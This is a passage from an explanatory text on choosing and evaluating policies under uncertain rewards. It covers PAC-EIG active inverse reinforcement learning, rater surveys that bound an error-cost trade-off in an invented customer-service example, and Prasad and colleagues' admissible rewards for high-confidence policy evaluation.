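When the evidence comes from demonstrations, the company has to choose which situations to show the expert. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this called PAC-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain. It aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

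PAC-EIG compares the current policy's action in each situation with every alternative. It labels the action as correct, approximately correct or wrong, depending on how much value the action loses relative to the alternative. The posterior over rewards implies a probability for each label. For every possible starting situation, PAC-EIG calculates how much a demonstration from there should reduce uncertainty about the labels, and it selects the most informative situation for the next demonstration.

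This differs from trying to learn the whole reward function. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth either 5 or 7, more demonstrations could reveal the exact reward but would not change the decision. An older method requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It failed completely in a simulated grid containing a "jail" with no exit. Every action in the jail was equally good, so the expert chose at random, and the method kept requesting demonstrations there without learning anything.

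Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations that PAC-EIG needs. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = δ = 0.1 and a fairly reliable expert, the limit is about 1.5 trillion, which is far too high to plan with. In experiments on a grid of that size, a variant of PAC-EIG reached the target after about 50 single-action demonstrations.

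That variant gives more weight to situations the policy visits often. It did clearly better than its rivals when only two starting points were possible, so much of the grid hardly mattered. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as a method designed to learn the whole reward function. When every square was an equally likely starting point, the new methods roughly matched a 2018 method by Brown, Cui and Niekum, which queries the expert where the policy's value at risk is highest. These results come from 16 random grids per experiment, with simulated experts whose reliability was given to the algorithm. The method also provides a Bayesian credible guarantee, which depends on the prior.

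### A question near the break-even point

The invented candidate resolves five more requests than the incumbent for every two extra harmful errors. The company can ask raters about this trade directly, with a choice between "five requests resolved with two harmful errors" and "none resolved, no errors". The first option scores 5 − 2λ and the second scores 0, so a rater who always picks the higher-scoring option will choose the first if λ is below 2.5 and the second if it is above 2.5.

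If raters choose the second option, λ is above 2.5 and the incumbent is better on the estimated rates. If they choose the first, the candidate is probably better, but it still won't pass, because the plausible set for λ would run up to 2.5, where the estimated value difference is zero and its lower bound in the original trial is −0.063. The candidate can pass only if the question tests a value of λ somewhat below 2.5, which leaves room for sampling error in the trial.

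With the original trial, the company could offer raters five resolved requests with four harmful errors, which splits the range of λ at 1.25. If raters accept that trade, the lowest bound on the value difference is 0.004 and the candidate passes. If a trial four times as large gave the same estimates, the company could offer seven resolved requests with four errors, which splits the range at 1.75. If raters accepted, the lowest bound would again be about 0.004. If the true λ is 2, the company will probably keep the incumbent with either trial, although the candidate is slightly better.

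Raters make mistakes, so the company needs more than one answer. Suppose it assumes only that raters share the same λ, answer independently and pick the better option at least half the time. If at least 61 of 100 raters accept the trade at 1.25, the company can conclude with at least 97.5% confidence that λ is below 1.25. It then no longer needs the staff records, because the candidate also passes at every lower λ down to zero. The survey would still be valid with the distracted customers described earlier, because they choose the better option 88% of the time.

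The company can use the trial results to choose the question, because the survey's confidence level is the same for any ratio. But if it tries several ratios until one leads to a pass, δ_R has to cover the chance of an error in any of them. The question must also describe the harm properly, including the cancelled orders that the survey about delivery dates left out.

Some people may find it hard to weigh a bundle of outcomes that affect different customers. Regan and Boutilier suggest a standard gamble, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one rather than answer a question about numbers. Here the certain outcome would be an unresolved request without an error, and the risky one would have a 5/9 chance of a resolution without an error and a 4/9 chance of an error without a resolution. This gamble also splits the range at 1.25, provided that people weigh the probabilities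 correctly.

### Keeping only rewards that the data can evaluate

Another way to reduce refusals is to limit which reward functions count. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, an earlier version of their 2020 paper, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) ask which rewards would allow the data to show an improvement, rather than the usual question of whether the data show one under a given reward.

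They call a reward function *admissible* if it meets two conditions. The best policy under that reward must have a value close to that of past behaviour. The data must also give a lower bound on the policy's value that is at least a set fraction of its estimated value. If a designer proposes a reward that fails either condition, the algorithm looks for the closest one that meets both. One intended use is deciding when to take hospital patients off mechanical ventilation, where doctors have several goals that are hard to combine into a single number.

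Prasad and colleagues illustrate the method with a point moving around a map. The true reward favours the top right corner, and the data are 1,000 trajectories from a policy that sometimes moved left by mistake. Rewards that favour moving left were easier to evaluate than rewards that favour moving down, because the data contained very few downward moves. With the strictest thresholds, the true reward was the only tested reward that remained. But the example shows that a demonstrator's mistakes can affect which rewards count as evaluable.

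The invented example shows the problem. Suppose the company applies the second condition to the value difference, keeping only the values of λ for which the 95% lower bound is at least half the estimate. It keeps λ = 0.5, where the estimate is 0.080 and the bound is 0.046, but drops λ = 1, where they are 0.060 and 0.023. The range, originally 0.5 to 3, shrinks to 0.5 to about 0.74. The candidate then passes at every remaining λ, although the company has learned nothing new about how much its customers dislike errors.

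Removing rewards makes the guarantee easier to meet, but it also changes what is guaranteed. A test over the remaining rewards limits the chance of accepting a policy that is worse under a reward the data can evaluate well. It doesn't limit the chance of accepting one that is worse under the true reward, which the company may have removed only because it was hard to evaluate. Prasad and colleagues' first condition is easier to defend, because if past decisions were nearly optimal, consistency with them is evidence about the true reward, as it was for the staff records. However, they present the condition as a way to keep policies close to past practice and do not assume that past decisions were optimal.

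The method is still useful for designing a reward because it can show a hospital which goals can be evaluated with its records. If a reward function remains plausible given the evidence about what people want, but cannot be evaluated with the available data, the hospital should collect more data or keep its current policy.
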